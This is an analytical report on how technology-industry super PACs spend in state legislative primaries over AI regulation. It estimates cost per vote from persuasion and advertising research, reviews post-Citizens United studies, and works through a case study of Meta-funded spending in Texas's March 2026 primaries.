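# Cheap influence in state legislative races on technology regulation, and how many supporters an AI safety bill needs

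## How outside money enters a state legislative race

State legislatures have moved ahead of Congress in regulating artificial intelligence, and their members win office in elections that most voters barely follow. In the 2026 election cycle, technology companies and investors spent heavily to elect state legislators who prefer lighter rules. Other donors, some of them also from AI companies, spent to elect people who want stricter ones. *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) reports that technology interests put tens of millions of dollars into legislative races in California alone. In a small race, a few hundred thousand dollars can outweigh everything else a voter sees. Legislators who vote for an AI safety bill, meaning a bill that puts safety duties on the developers of the most capable AI models, may therefore face a well-funded opponent at the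 next election. Such a bill may need more supporters than a bare majority before it stops being worthwhile to spend money on defeating any one of them.

### Contributions and independent expenditures

American election law separates contributions to a candidate, which are limited, from spending by other people on the candidate's behalf. In California, a person or company may give a candidate for the state Senate or Assembly at most $5,900 per election, according to *State Contribution Limits and Voluntary Expenditure Ceilings* from the Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), the state's campaign finance regulator. The primary and the general election count separately, so one company can give one Assembly candidate $11,800 over the year. The limit for a candidate for governor is $39,200 per election.

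Contribution limits do not apply to independent expenditures. The FPPC's *Committee Qualification* manual defines these as payments for communications that expressly urge a vote for or against a clearly identified candidate or ballot measure, made without coordinating with the candidate or acting at the candidate's request. A company can therefore spend $1 million of its own on mailers and television time in an Assembly race, but it may not ask the campaign what the mailers should say.

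In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the US Supreme Court held that preventing corruption does not justify limits on independent expenditures. A federal appeals court reasoned in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* the same year that the government therefore had no grounds to limit contributions to groups that only spend independently. According to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the second ruling left registration and reporting duties in place. These rulings led to super PACs, committees that may raise and spend without limit as long as they stay independent of candidates. State-level committees work the same way, and this report calls both super PACs. In California, a committee that gives to state candidates may accept up to $9,800 a year from each donor, while a committee that does not may accept any amount.

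An outside group with $1 million can outspend a California Assembly candidate who has accepted the state's voluntary spending ceiling, which is $784,000 for a primary. Candidates who accept the ceiling may buy space for a statement in the voter guide. In a primary for governor the ceiling is $11,767,000, so $1 million is less than a tenth of what a candidate who accepts it may spend.

Technology money has become a large part of this outside spending. Johnson and Kimelman found that Google, Meta and other technology interests supplied at least 20% of all contributions to outside groups active in California's 2026 legislative races and helped fund five of the ten biggest spenders.

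### Primaries and safe seats

Before the general election in November, most states hold primaries, in which voters choose each party's nominee. A closed primary is limited to voters registered with the party, while an open primary allows any voter to take part, though in only one party's contest. *Primary Election Types* (2025), a guide from the federal Election Assistance Commission, lists ten states with closed primaries and 22 whose primaries are open to everyone or at least to voters with no party. Other counts differ because many states' rules fall between closed and open.

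The Movement Advancement Project (2026), a think tank, classifies New York's primaries as closed, Texas's as open, and those of Illinois and Indiana as semi-open. Voters in Illinois and Indiana may take either party's ballot but have to ask for it openly. If no candidate in a Texas primary wins more than half the vote, the top two compete in a runoff a few weeks later, which gives outside groups a second chance to spend.

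California has no party primaries for its legislature. All candidates appear on one primary ballot, and the top two advance to the November general election, whatever their parties. That election takes place even if one candidate won a majority in the primary, according to the California Secretary of State's *What is a voter-nominated office?*. Two Democrats can therefore face each other in November, and Republican voters can help decide which one wins.

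Primaries matter because so many districts are safe, meaning that one party always wins them by a wide margin. In a safe Democratic district with a party primary, the Democratic nominee will almost certainly win the seat, so far fewer voters make the real choice months earlier. An outside group that dislikes a legislator's vote on AI can back another member of the same party instead of persuading the district to change parties. MultiState, a government relations firm, points out that an incumbent in a safe district has a harder time winning renomination in an open or top-two primary than in a closed one, because independents and moderates can vote against them. A closed primary is limited to registered party members, which makes it cheaper to reach all the voters, but they are also the voters most likely to know the incumbent. Primaries are usually easiest to influence when no incumbent is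 running.

### Who spends

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has aimed most directly at state legislatures. It announced $45 million for a national committee, the American Technology Excellence Project, and $20 million for a California one. Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* reported that the national committee would support state candidates from both parties, and listed its stated aims as defending US technology companies, advocating AI progress and putting parents in charge of how their children use apps and AI. By August 2026 the two committees had refunded $25 million to Meta, according to Anastasakos (2026) in *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, which draws on New York Times reporting. That leaves $40 million of the announced total. A spokesperson spoke of "adjustments" and would not say more.

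Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its largest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The network wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reported at the launch that it aimed to defeat candidates who favour stricter rules. It has one arm for each party and has spent mostly on races for Congress. Its funding became less certain when Brockman told OpenAI staff that there would be no second gift of $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

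Public First, the main network on the other side, was started some months after Leading the Future to counter it, and supports stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave it $1 million. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic itself has given millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on the condition that none of it goes to elections. The effect of that condition is hard to judge, because a gift for a group's policy work can free other donors' money for campaigns. Together, Public First and Leading the Future put $50.7 million into the 2026 congressional primaries.

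Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network, is older than these three and was their model. Its largest backers have been the crypto firms Coinbase and Ripple, along with Andreessen Horowitz. Sledge describes the method as building a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who favour unwelcome regulation, and giving generously to allies in both parties. Fairshake spent $154.5 million on the 2026 elections, almost all of it on Congress. A spokesman advertised wins in 86 of 93 races, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were already clear or likely favourites, and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. About half the money went to candidates who lost. A win rate that includes so many favourites is weak evidence of what the spending changed, and the same caution applies to any committee that publishes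 one.

### The argument over state rules

The companies publicly argue for uniform rules, saying that fifty different sets would slow development and give China an advantage. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) found this position remarkably consistent across the industry's committees. When Meta launched its national committee in 2025, its vice president for public policy, Brian Rice, complained of a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations", and a spokesperson counted 1,100 state technology proposals that year. The companies respond to the charge that they are buying legislatures by saying that they advocate for themselves like any other interest group.

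Critics object to the spending whatever the merits of uniform rules. The Campaign Legal Center, which works for tighter campaign finance law, argues in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that a very small number of companies and executives with a direct financial stake are drowning out everyone else who has views on AI. It puts their gifts to super PACs and to "dark money" groups, which do not disclose their donors, at more than $180 million before the 2026 midterms. The total includes money from Anthropic, which favours stricter rules, so the complaint is about who pays and how much, whichever side they support. The group wants fuller disclosure, better enforcement of the ban on coordination and, eventually, an end to unlimited spending by corporations and billionaires.

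Three states have passed laws aimed at developers of the most advanced models, and the resulting patchwork is mild. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework (an account of how they assess and manage serious risks) and report safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois' SB 315 is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027, but it adds annual independent audits from 2028, which no state had required before (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). A developer that reports every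 incident within 72 hours also meets California's deadline. The companies' argument would be stronger if states began to impose conflicting duties, or if dozens more passed their own laws.

### When targeting pays

Each of these laws had to pass through the same steps. In every state except Nebraska, which has one chamber, a bill needs a majority in both a lower house and a senate, usually after committee approval in each. Both chambers must agree on the same text, which the governor then signs or vetoes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber in California and New York and three-fifths in Illinois. An opponent needs to win at only one of these steps to stop a bill. They could try to change a few seats in whichever chamber is closer or help elect a friendly governor, which costs far more per race but requires only one victory.

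Suppose an opponent picks the legislature and considers targeting one backer, a legislator who votes for the bill. Four quantities matter. *C* is the cost of the campaign. *p* is the rise it causes in the chance that the seat goes to someone who opposes the bill. *q* is the chance that this one seat is pivotal, so that the bill fails if the seat changes hands and passes if it does not. *V* is what the bill's failure is worth to the spender, in dollars. Counting only the effect on that seat, targeting pays when

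*p* × *q* × *V* > *C*.

In a hypothetical race, a company spends $600,000 and raises the opponent's chance of winning from 40% to 50%, so *p* is 0.1. Dividing the cost by *p* gives $6 million per seat changed. If the company would gain $200 million from the bill's failure and the seat has a 5% chance of being pivotal (*q*), a changed seat is worth $10 million and the campaign is profitable. If *q* is 2%, the seat is worth $4 million and the campaign loses money. Extra backers lower *q*, because the more votes a bill has to spare, the less likely any one of them is to decide the outcome.

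Public filings show only *C*, so *p*, *q* and *V* have to be estimated. *p* is especially easy to overstate, because a committee that backs likely winners will appear to have caused victories that would have happened anyway. The inequality also omits legislators who may change their votes after watching a colleague lose, even if nobody has spent money against them. White attributes much of the crypto committees' leverage in Congress to this fear. If *F* is the value of those changed votes, targeting is worth the cost when *p* × *q* × *V* + *F* exceeds *C*.

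## Why a dollar can move more in a small primary

Outside money can go further in a small primary than in a statewide race, partly because there are fewer votes to move. Five percentage points of the vote is 1,000 people when 20,000 cast ballots and 300,000 when 6 million do. Each vote may also cost less to move, because voters in a primary have no party label to go by, often know little about the candidates and see few other ads. This second reason depends on how people respond to campaigns, and researchers have tested some parts of it much better than others.

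### How the two effects multiply

The cost of a campaign, *C*, depends on how many votes it has to move and what each one costs:

*C* = *N* × *s* × *k*.

*N* is the number of people who vote, *s* is the swing as a share of the vote, and *k* is the amount spent for each person who switches candidate.

If an outside group wants a five-point swing in a governor's race with 6 million voters, and each vote costs $125 to move, the swing costs $37.5 million. In a state House primary with 20,000 voters, the same swing at the same price per vote costs $125,000. If primary voters are easier to persuade and each vote costs only $50 to move, the total falls to $50,000. The smaller electorate cuts the cost by a factor of 300 and the lower price per vote cuts it by another factor of 2.5, for a combined factor of 750.

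The $125 is close to a published estimate for television advertising in governors' races. The $50 is invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. At $500 per vote, four times the price in the governor's race, the swing in the small primary would still cost only $500,000. A vote in the primary would have to cost 300 times as much as one in the governor's race to cancel the effect of scale. Some costs, such as polling and producing an advertisement, do not shrink with the district, which narrows the gap a little. A governor is also worth more to a spender than one legislator is.

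A swing has value only if it changes who wins. Suppose the forecast margin in a two-candidate race follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. A five-point swing changes the margin by 10 points, because each voter who switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. If the race was tied, the swing raises the chance of winning for the candidate it helps from 50% to 84%, so *p* is 0.34. If that candidate was 30 points behind, the chance rises from about 0.1% to 2%, and *p* is 0.02. At $50,000 for the swing, the cost per seat changed is about $150,000 in the tied race and $2.3 million in the lopsided one. A race for an open seat is more likely to resemble the tied race, while a race against a well-liked incumbent is more likely to resemble the lopsided one.

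### Reaching one district

A group that wants to influence a single district needs to reach its voters without paying to reach everyone else. Mail works well for this because states keep lists of registered voters showing who voted in which past elections. The group can use these lists to send mailers only to households that usually vote in the relevant primary. Digital ads can target the same list or a set of ZIP codes, though less exactly.

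Broadcast television is an inefficient way to reach voters in a small primary, because stations sell advertising by media market, and the Los Angeles market covers more than thirty of California's 80 Assembly districts. About 97% of the people who see an advertisement there cannot vote in any given Assembly race, and many of the rest will not vote in the primary. A far larger share of the same audience can vote for governor. Federal law entitles candidates, but not outside groups, to a station's lowest rates in the weeks before an election.

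Idaho's secretary of state told KTVB, a Boise television station, that independent expenditures typically reach voters as mailers or as television and radio attacks. Outside spenders put $3.99 million into the state's legislative primaries in 2026, up from $3.34 million in 2024, according to Idaho Education News' *PAC spending winners and losers from the May primary*. The 2026 total averages about $38,000 for each of the 105 seats. In North Carolina's 2016 legislative primaries, Facing South's *Outside money wins in North Carolina's legislative primaries* (2016) counted about $1.4 million in outside money and 32 contested races that received some of it, an average of about $44,000 per race. A group that spends $300,000 on one such race is spending several times the average.

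J-PAL's *Does Campaign Spending Work in the United States?*, a summary of experiments by the political scientist Alan Gerber, reports that a challenger gained one vote of margin for every 12 households that received the campaign's mail. If mailing a household throughout a campaign costs $5, which is only a guess, the challenger pays $60 per vote of margin, or $120 per voter who switches. Incumbents who sent mail gained nothing measurable. In *Does campaign spending work?*, Gerber argues that incumbents spend to protect themselves against the small chance of losing, so their campaigns add few votes in a typical year. This difference would help a group trying to remove an incumbent, but the evidence for it comes from a handful of campaigns.

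### What voters know about their legislators

How far a dollar goes in a small primary depends partly on how much voters already know about the candidates. A voter who has never heard of either candidate has no existing opinion to change, so a single mailer may provide most of what that voter knows on election day.

*What Americans Know About Statehouse Democracy* (Rogers, 2023) reports a 2018 national survey of about 1,000 people, with more than 30 questions about state politics. Of those surveyed, 79% recognised their governor's name and knew the governor's party, but only 9% could name their representative in the lower house of the state legislature. Another 11% named their member of Congress instead. Rogers asked the question in the weeks before an election, when many of those representatives were campaigning, and accepted a surname alone as correct.

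The comparison between 79% and 9% overstates the gap, because recognising a name is easier than recalling one. Rogers also cites Tennessee surveys that tested voters on both kinds of legislator in the same way. About 21% of voters could recall their member of the US House, and fewer than 10% could recall their state senator or state representative. When voters could choose from five names, the figures rose to 43% and 26%. In these surveys, state legislators were roughly half as well known as members of Congress. In the Niskanen Center interview *Can state politicians be held accountable to the public?*, Rogers attributed much of the ignorance to the media and some to a general lack of interest.

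More people know about parties. In the national survey, 53% could say which party controlled their state's lower house. That knowledge is often enough to choose a candidate in a general election, because the ballot lists each candidate's party, but it doesn't help voters choose between two members of the same party.

These surveys cover the general public, and primary voters tend to know more, especially in closed primaries, so a campaign has less ignorance to exploit than the 9% figure suggests. An outside group also needs a candidate to support. Rogers's *Accountability in State Legislatures* reports that more than a third of incumbent legislators run unopposed in both the primary and the general election. To replace one of them, the group would have to recruit a challenger before it could advertise.

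### Persuasion without a party label

The best evidence on party labels comes from field experiments, in which a real campaign contacts randomly chosen voters and researchers compare their choices with those of voters it didn't contact. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 existing studies and added nine of their own.

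In the existing studies, contact within two months of a general election changed the vote by an average of 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that campaigns persuade about one in every 800 voters they contact, and their most optimistic estimate is one in 175. They then worked with Working America, a national canvassing organisation, to measure the effect of doorstep conversations more precisely, since these ought to be the most persuasive form of contact. With the new studies included, the average effect of personal contact was 0.58 points, still statistically indistinguishable from zero.

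They attribute this to the party label. Most voters agree with one party on most issues, and by autumn they have heard what they wanted to know about the candidates, so another leaflet gives them no reason to vote for the other party. In a primary, the label does not distinguish the candidates, so new information should influence voters more.

The results for primaries fit that prediction but are much less certain. Seven estimates average 4.5 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 10.4. Kalla and Broockman describe the effects as clear and significant, although this interval includes zero. Three of the seven estimates come from a single study with very wide margins of error, and one of those is 42 points with an interval from 5 to 80. The two precise estimates are 1.4 points for a mail campaign and 0.4 points for automated phone calls. If a group mailed all 20,000 voters in a small primary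 and moved the result by 1.4 points, it would gain 280 votes. That could decide a close race for an open seat but would not threaten a popular incumbent.

Ballot measures also lack party labels, and campaigns on them moved votes by an average of 3.2 points (interval 1.4 to 5.0). This evidence is firmer than the evidence for primaries, but voting on a policy differs from choosing between two people.

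Kalla and Broockman's own experiments include one in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, a competitive race for an open seat. Working America canvassed voters six weeks before the election. A week after the canvassing, support for its candidate was about 11 points higher among people who had agreed to talk. The difference was still nine points in a survey in the last week of the campaign, but that survey had too few responses to rule out chance. Philadelphia has far more voters than a legislative district, and a mayoral race gets more coverage, so the result is better evidence about the effect of missing party labels than about the effect of a small electorate.

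In another comparison, from North Carolina in 2016, canvassers talked to voters about the races for president and US Senate, then offered them leaflets about the race for governor and a nonpartisan seat on the state Supreme Court. By the study's conversion method, support rose by about nine points in the court race and about four in the governor's race, and only the effect in the court race was statistically significant. The same people received both leaflets at the same time. But voters also knew much more about the candidates for governor, so the missing party label may not explain the whole gap, and the gap itself could be due to chance.

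Two experiments in state legislative races suggest that voters' low knowledge alone does not make votes cheap to win. In a 2015 special election in Washington state, where candidates and outside groups spent nearly $2 million, Working America's canvass raised support for its candidate by six points. After the election, the effect was only about two points and could not be distinguished from zero. An older study by Doherty and Adler, which Kalla and Broockman reanalysed, tested mail in state legislative general elections. Mailers sent months ahead raised support by three points, but the gain had vanished by election day, and the same mailers sent close to the election had no clear effect. Voters could see party labels in both experiments.

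Persuasion in primaries may fade too. Kalla and Broockman expected some fading but could not test it, because nearly every primary experiment they found took place close to the election. A group can avoid this problem by spending in the final weeks.

Kalla and Broockman found one way to persuade people late in a general election. A campaign can run early experiments to find out which kinds of voters respond, then concentrate on them. Their shorter summary, *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017), reports that this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state than ordinary targeting did. The experiments require thousands of voters, so the method suits large races better than a primary with 20,000 voters.

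### Television by level of office

Studies of television advertising can test the effect of low voter knowledge separately, by comparing offices whose candidates all carry party labels. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022), in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, studied more than 4,500 general election races between 2000 and 2018. They counted the advertisements for each side that ran in each county during the last two months of a campaign, then looked at how the vote changed as the balance of advertisements changed.

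Campaigns advertise where they expect to do well, which could make advertising look more effective than it is. To deal with this, Sides and colleagues compared neighbouring counties in the same state on opposite sides of a media market boundary. Such counties are usually similar, but their residents see different amounts of advertising for reasons that have little to do with the residents themselves. The estimates below come from this comparison.

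| Office | Points of vote share gained from 100 more advertisements than the opponent | Estimated cost per vote |
|---|---|---|
| President | 0.018 | $365 |
| US Senate | 0.038 | $200 |
| Governor | 0.055 | $125 |
| US House | 0.084 | – |
| State attorney general | 0.192 | – |
| State treasurer | 0.352 | – |

An advertisement for a state treasurer is almost 20 times as effective as one for a president. Surveys suggest this is because voters know less about candidates for lower offices. 15% of respondents could not say how liberal or conservative the presidential candidates were, compared with 37% for Senate candidates and 47% for House candidates. Advertising had little or no effect on which party's supporters turned out, so it seems to work mostly by changing voters' minds.

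The effects are still small in absolute terms. Sides and colleagues calculated that moving the balance of advertising from extremely favourable to one party to extremely favourable to the other would shift the vote by half a point in a presidential race, 1.35 points in a governor's race and 1.5 points in a treasurer's race. The totals for the two state offices are close because campaigns for treasurer run few advertisements. An outside group that advertises heavily in a treasurer's race may get the higher return without much competition.

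Sides and colleagues included no state legislative races and removed advertisements for primaries, so the table doesn't show how much advertising moves votes in a legislative primary. The effect may be larger than in a race for treasurer, because legislative candidates are probably less familiar to voters. But most people who see a television advertisement live outside any one district. If an advertisement costs the same whatever the office, the table implies a price of about $20 per vote for treasurer, where every viewer in the state can vote in the race. If only one viewer in thirty lives in the legislative district, the same effect per viewer would cost $600 per vote. Voters' low knowledge of the candidates may make legislative votes cheap, but probably only for groups that use mail, digital advertising or canvassers.

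*Estimating the persuasive effects of advertising in presidential primary elections* (2025) covers the contests from 2000 to 2016 and finds that television advertisements raised both the popularity and the vote share of the candidates who ran them. Negative advertisements were more effective than positive ones, but only candidates who were polling well lost support when attacked. This supports the idea that advertising can change votes when the candidates share a party, even in heavily covered races. If the pattern holds in state legislative primaries, attacks would hurt a front-runner more than an obscure candidate.

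Party labels do not distinguish the candidates in either legislative or statewide primaries, so their absence cannot explain why a legislative primary would be cheaper to influence. The difference has to come from voters knowing less and seeing less competing advertising. Statewide primaries are not always crowded with advertising, though. In Montana's 2026 Democratic primary for US Senate, NOTUS reported that two rival super PACs accounted for almost all of the more than $2 million spent on advertisements, while the candidates bought no television or digital advertising.

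### State legislatures after *Citizens United*

Researchers can study outside spending in state legislatures directly because *Citizens United* changed the law in only some states. Before the 2010 ruling, roughly half the states restricted independent spending by corporations, most of them with outright bans. The ruling ended those restrictions, and the other states had none. Researchers can compare how results changed in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. If both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, any extra change in the states that lost their restrictions is the effect of the ruling.

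*The Business of American Democracy* (Klumpp, Mialon and Williams, 2016) found that the ruling raised Republicans' chance of winning a state House race by about 4 percentage points, and by 10 or more in several states. The same economists' 2012 working paper, *Money Talks*, analysed 31,080 legislative races from 2000 to 2010 and put the rise at 2 to 3 points. It found no significant change in the number of candidates or in direct donations to them, so it attributed the gains to independent spending. The economists could not check this race by race because most states did not require full disclosure. They relied on Spencer and Wood's count of 18 states, in which independent spending roughly doubled in the states that had lost bans relative to those that never had them.

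Abdul-Razzak, Prato and Wolton used the same method in *After citizens united* (2020) and also found that the change helped Republicans and made legislatures more conservative. In an earlier article for The Monkey Cage, *How Citizens United gave Republicans a bonanza of seats* (2017), they put the Republican gain at five percentage points of the seats in an average legislature. They found a gain of as much as 12 points in states with weak unions and strong corporations, and no discernible effect where unions were strong and corporations relatively weak. This suggests that outside money changes results mainly when the other side lacks comparable resources.

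Outside groups spent $2.6 million on North Carolina's 2010 elections, nearly 92% of it for Republicans, according to *Money Talks*. Groups connected with Art Pope, the head of a discount store chain, supplied 72% of the total and targeted 27 races, which comes to about $70,000 per race if they spent all of their money there. Republicans won 20 of those races and took control of both chambers, although some of the seats would have changed hands anyway.

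Republicans did very well across the country in 2010. If the national swing was stronger in the states with bans for some unrelated reason, these studies would wrongly attribute the difference to *Citizens United*. Klumpp and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing individual states with a weighted mix of others that had voted similarly in the past. CBS News' *Citizens United ruling has boosted Republicans in state races* quotes them on nine states where they had documented corporate-funded campaigns for Republicans. In all of them except Pennsylvania, Republicans did significantly better than in the comparison mix. But an older study by La Raja and Schaffner found that state limits on corporate money from 1935 to 2009 had no effect on which party controlled government. That period ended before super PACs existed, so both results may be right.

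These studies come closest to covering the legislatures that matter for AI bills, and they measure seats rather than opinions. But they mostly cover general elections. They don't show how much a dollar buys, or whether a company could use the same money to replace one Democrat with another in a primary.

### What is missing, and when money stops working

Researchers have measured how little people know about their legislators, how weak persuasion is in general elections, and how much more effective television advertisements are in races for more obscure offices. They have weaker evidence that campaigns persuade more people when party labels are absent. None of these studies measures the price of a vote in a state legislative primary, so the claim that these factors combine to make votes there unusually cheap is an inference.

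Research on primaries has focused on Congress. West (2016), in *Congressional Primaries*, examined three decades of contributions from ideological groups outside the district and found a discernible effect on results. Barton (2026), in *Illinois' Democratic Primaries*, reports that candidates backed by ideological groups now defeat establishment incumbents about four times as often as they used to. Barton works for Unite America, which campaigns to change the primary system. Part of the increase could reflect voters' growing dissatisfaction with party establishments, which would help these challengers even without the money.

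Even if a campaign can win its first votes cheaply, later ones will probably cost more. A $1 million campaign in a primary with 20,000 voters can spend $50 per voter, enough for 50 mailers each at $1 apiece. The first few tell people who the candidate is, but the fiftieth probably gets thrown away. Sides and colleagues found little sign of diminishing returns in television advertising except at very high volumes, but in a small primary even a modest budget can mean extreme spending per voter. In the equation above, *k* rises as the campaign tries to raise *s*, so doubling the money should produce much less than double the swing.

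New York City's 2025 primaries show how expensive votes can become. City Council districts are small, and most of the competition takes place in the Democratic primary. Citizens Union (2025), a local good-government group, found that outside groups failed to elect their preferred candidates in five of the nine competitive council races in which they spent more than $300,000, which is not a terrible record for contests that were in doubt. In one Queens district they spent $864,000 supporting a candidate who received 1,792 votes, or $482 per vote. Some of those people would have voted for the candidate anyway, so each additional vote cost more than that. The city matches small donations with public money, which gives candidates without wealthy supporters enough to introduce themselves to voters. State legislative candidates in most places have no such help, so outside groups may do better there.

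Strong local organisations are another obstacle to outside money. Barton argues that outside spending works most reliably when a party's usual coalition is divided, and fails when unions, elected officials and the local party unite behind one candidate. An endorsement from a trusted official gives voters some of the guidance they would get from a party label in November. Organisations can also get people to the polls, which matters more when turnout is low, since an extra 500 supporters could easily decide a legislative primary but would decide few governor's races.

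Independent spending also seems less effective than a candidate's own. In US Senate elections, an analysis from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that campaigns' own spending had five times the effect of independent expenditures, and that outside money spent against incumbents did not reduce their vote share. Senators are much better known than state legislators, so the result may not carry over. But the ban on coordinating with candidates handicaps super PACs in any race.

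Opponents can also afford to respond in a small primary. Few allies of a candidate for governor could match a $37.5 million campaign, but a union or a rival super PAC can match $300,000 in a legislative primary if it notices in time. A group that spends late and without warning therefore has a better chance of being the only one voters hear from.

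## Texas, March 2026: technology money from comptroller to state House

Forge the Future Project, a super PAC funded by Meta, supported Republicans for three levels of state office on the same Texas ballot, so its spending can be compared across races of very different sizes. Texas lets individuals give candidates as much as they like but bars corporations from contributing, so independent spending is the main way for Meta to help a candidate win.

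Waltens, an editor at the conservative news site Texas Scorecard, added up the figures in the committee's filings. Meta gave the committee $1.365 million in February alone, and the committee spent more than $1.2 million on digital advertising, mail and phone calls for the March 3 primary. All the spending on Waltens's list supported candidates, and none of it went to defeat a legislator over a vote on AI. We can therefore learn less from these races about targeting opponents than about how much money can add to a favored candidate's campaign.

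### Spending per ballot

The table compares the committee's spending with the official count in each Republican primary.

| Office | Candidate | Committee's spending | Ballots cast | Spending per ballot | Candidate's share | Closest rival's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comptroller | Kelly Hancock | $495,000 | 2,075,347 | $0.24 | 23.7% | 57.4% |
| Senate, district 3 | Trent Ashby | $194,000 | 115,641 | $1.68 | 62.3% | 37.7% |
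| Senate, district 22 | David Cook | $174,000 | 85,837 | $2.03 | 67.3% | 24.0% |
| Senate, district 4 | Brett Ligon | $152,000 | 88,529 | $1.72 | 74.5% | 25.5% |
| House, district 5 | Cole Hefner | $38,000 | 29,354 | $1.29 | 76.5% | 23.5% |
| House, district 8 | Cody Harris | $38,000 | 25,769 | $1.47 | 74.7% | 25.3% |

The committee also supported six other House incumbents, with amounts from just under $9,000, for Janie Lopez, to about $30,000. In a primary with 25,000 ballots, these amounts would come to about $1.20 per ballot or less. All six won renomination.

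Hancock received about 40% of the money, but the committee spent seven times as much per ballot on the Senate races as on his. It lost his race, the big one, and won all the small ones, as the scale effect predicts. Judging by the margins, the money probably didn't decide any of them.

### The comptroller's race

The comptroller collects the state's taxes and manages its finances. Governor Greg Abbott appointed Hancock acting comptroller in 2025 and endorsed him for a full term. Hancock's main opponent, former state senator Don Huffines, lent his campaign $10 million for mail and airtime, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), and won outright in a race observers had expected to go to a runoff. The loan alone equaled $4.82 per ballot, about 20 times what Meta's committee spent. Huffines also had a late endorsement from President Trump.

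A University of Houston and YouGov poll in late January, before most of Meta's money arrived, had Huffines at 33%, Railroad Commissioner Christi Craddick at 21% and Hancock at 13%, with 29% undecided. Hancock finished almost 11 points above his poll result and overtook Craddick, while Huffines finished 24 points above his. The committee's advertising may have helped Hancock, but so may Abbott's endorsement and Hancock's own campaign.

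To force a runoff, Hancock's side needed about 153,000 of Huffines's voters to choose someone else. The mail experiments suggest a rough cost of $120 per voter who switches, so a runoff would have cost about $18.4 million. At that rate, the $495,000 that the committee spent would have moved about 4,100 voters, or 0.2% of the total. This was far too few to change the result, so the committee's defeat doesn't show that its advertising failed to persuade anyone.

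### Three open Senate seats

At the same $120 per voter, the $194,000 spent on Ashby would have moved about 1,600 voters, or 1.4% of those who took part. That is seven times the effect in the comptroller's race for well under half the money. But Ashby won by 28,509 votes, so the committee could have decided the race only by winning over more than 14,000 of his opponent's voters, at less than $14 each. The equivalent figures are about $9 for Cook and $7 for Ligon. No experiment discussed so far found persuasion that cheap, and these candidates had other advantages that explain their leads.

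Ashby and Cook were sitting state representatives, and Ligon was the district attorney of Montgomery County. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who then controlled which bills reached a vote in the Senate, endorsed Cook and Ligon, as The Texas Tribune reported. Patrick stayed out of Ashby's race.

Large sums can make an unknown candidate familiar to voters without persuading them to support that candidate. One businessman gave Ashby's opponent, Rhonda Ward, about $2 million, which was almost her entire budget and ten times what Meta's committee spent on Ashby. His money came to $46 for each vote she received. Ward, a first-time candidate who had pledged to support a referendum on leaving the United States, lost by almost 25 points.

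### When the money was big enough to matter

Other groups spent much more per voter in that day's House primaries. Texans for Lawsuit Reform, a business-backed group that wants to limit injury lawsuits, spent $424,000 defending Representative Angelia Orr, and a casino company's committee added $146,000. Together they spent $570,000, about as much as Meta's committee spent on Hancock. That was $24 for each of the 23,732 ballots cast in the Republican primary in Orr's district.

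Orr won by 2,728 votes, so she would have lost if 1,365 of her voters had chosen her opponent. The money could therefore have saved her even if changing each vote cost $400, while the same sum could have made little difference in the comptroller's race. Nobody can say whether it did save her, because Trump and Abbott had also endorsed her, and her opponent had support from the oil billionaire Tim Dunn.

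Texans for Lawsuit Reform spent at least $2.2 million on Fred Tate, a businessman running for an open House seat in Tarrant County. Tate, who also had Abbott's endorsement, lost to Armin Mizani, the mayor of Keller. Tate and Ward each had around $2 million in support in districts where a few hundred thousand dollars is a lot, and both lost, which fits the earlier argument about diminishing returns.

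### What a safe incumbent offers

Meta's committee spent a little over $200,000 on its eight House incumbents, and all eight won their primaries. Only two of the 74 House Republicans who sought renomination lost, so eight chosen at random would have had about a 79% chance of all winning. In 2024, when Abbott and his allies targeted opponents of school vouchers, 15 lost.

For an incumbent who would win anyway, *p* is close to zero, so the money can't be justified by its effect on who holds the seat. It is more likely to buy goodwill and access, meaning that the legislator takes the company's calls and hears its case before writing a bill. This reasoning applies even more clearly to Google, which gives to both parties and so cannot be trying to change which of them wins. E&E News' *Tech cash flows to Texas lawmakers debating data centers* reports that Google has donated tens of thousands of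 dollars to the Republican and Democratic caucuses in both chambers of the Texas Legislature over two years.

Meta had reasons to want Texas legislators to listen to it. It owns data centers in the state, and before the November election the leaders of both chambers had listed data centers among their priorities for the 2027 session. Waltens notes that Meta has not published its legislative goals in Texas.

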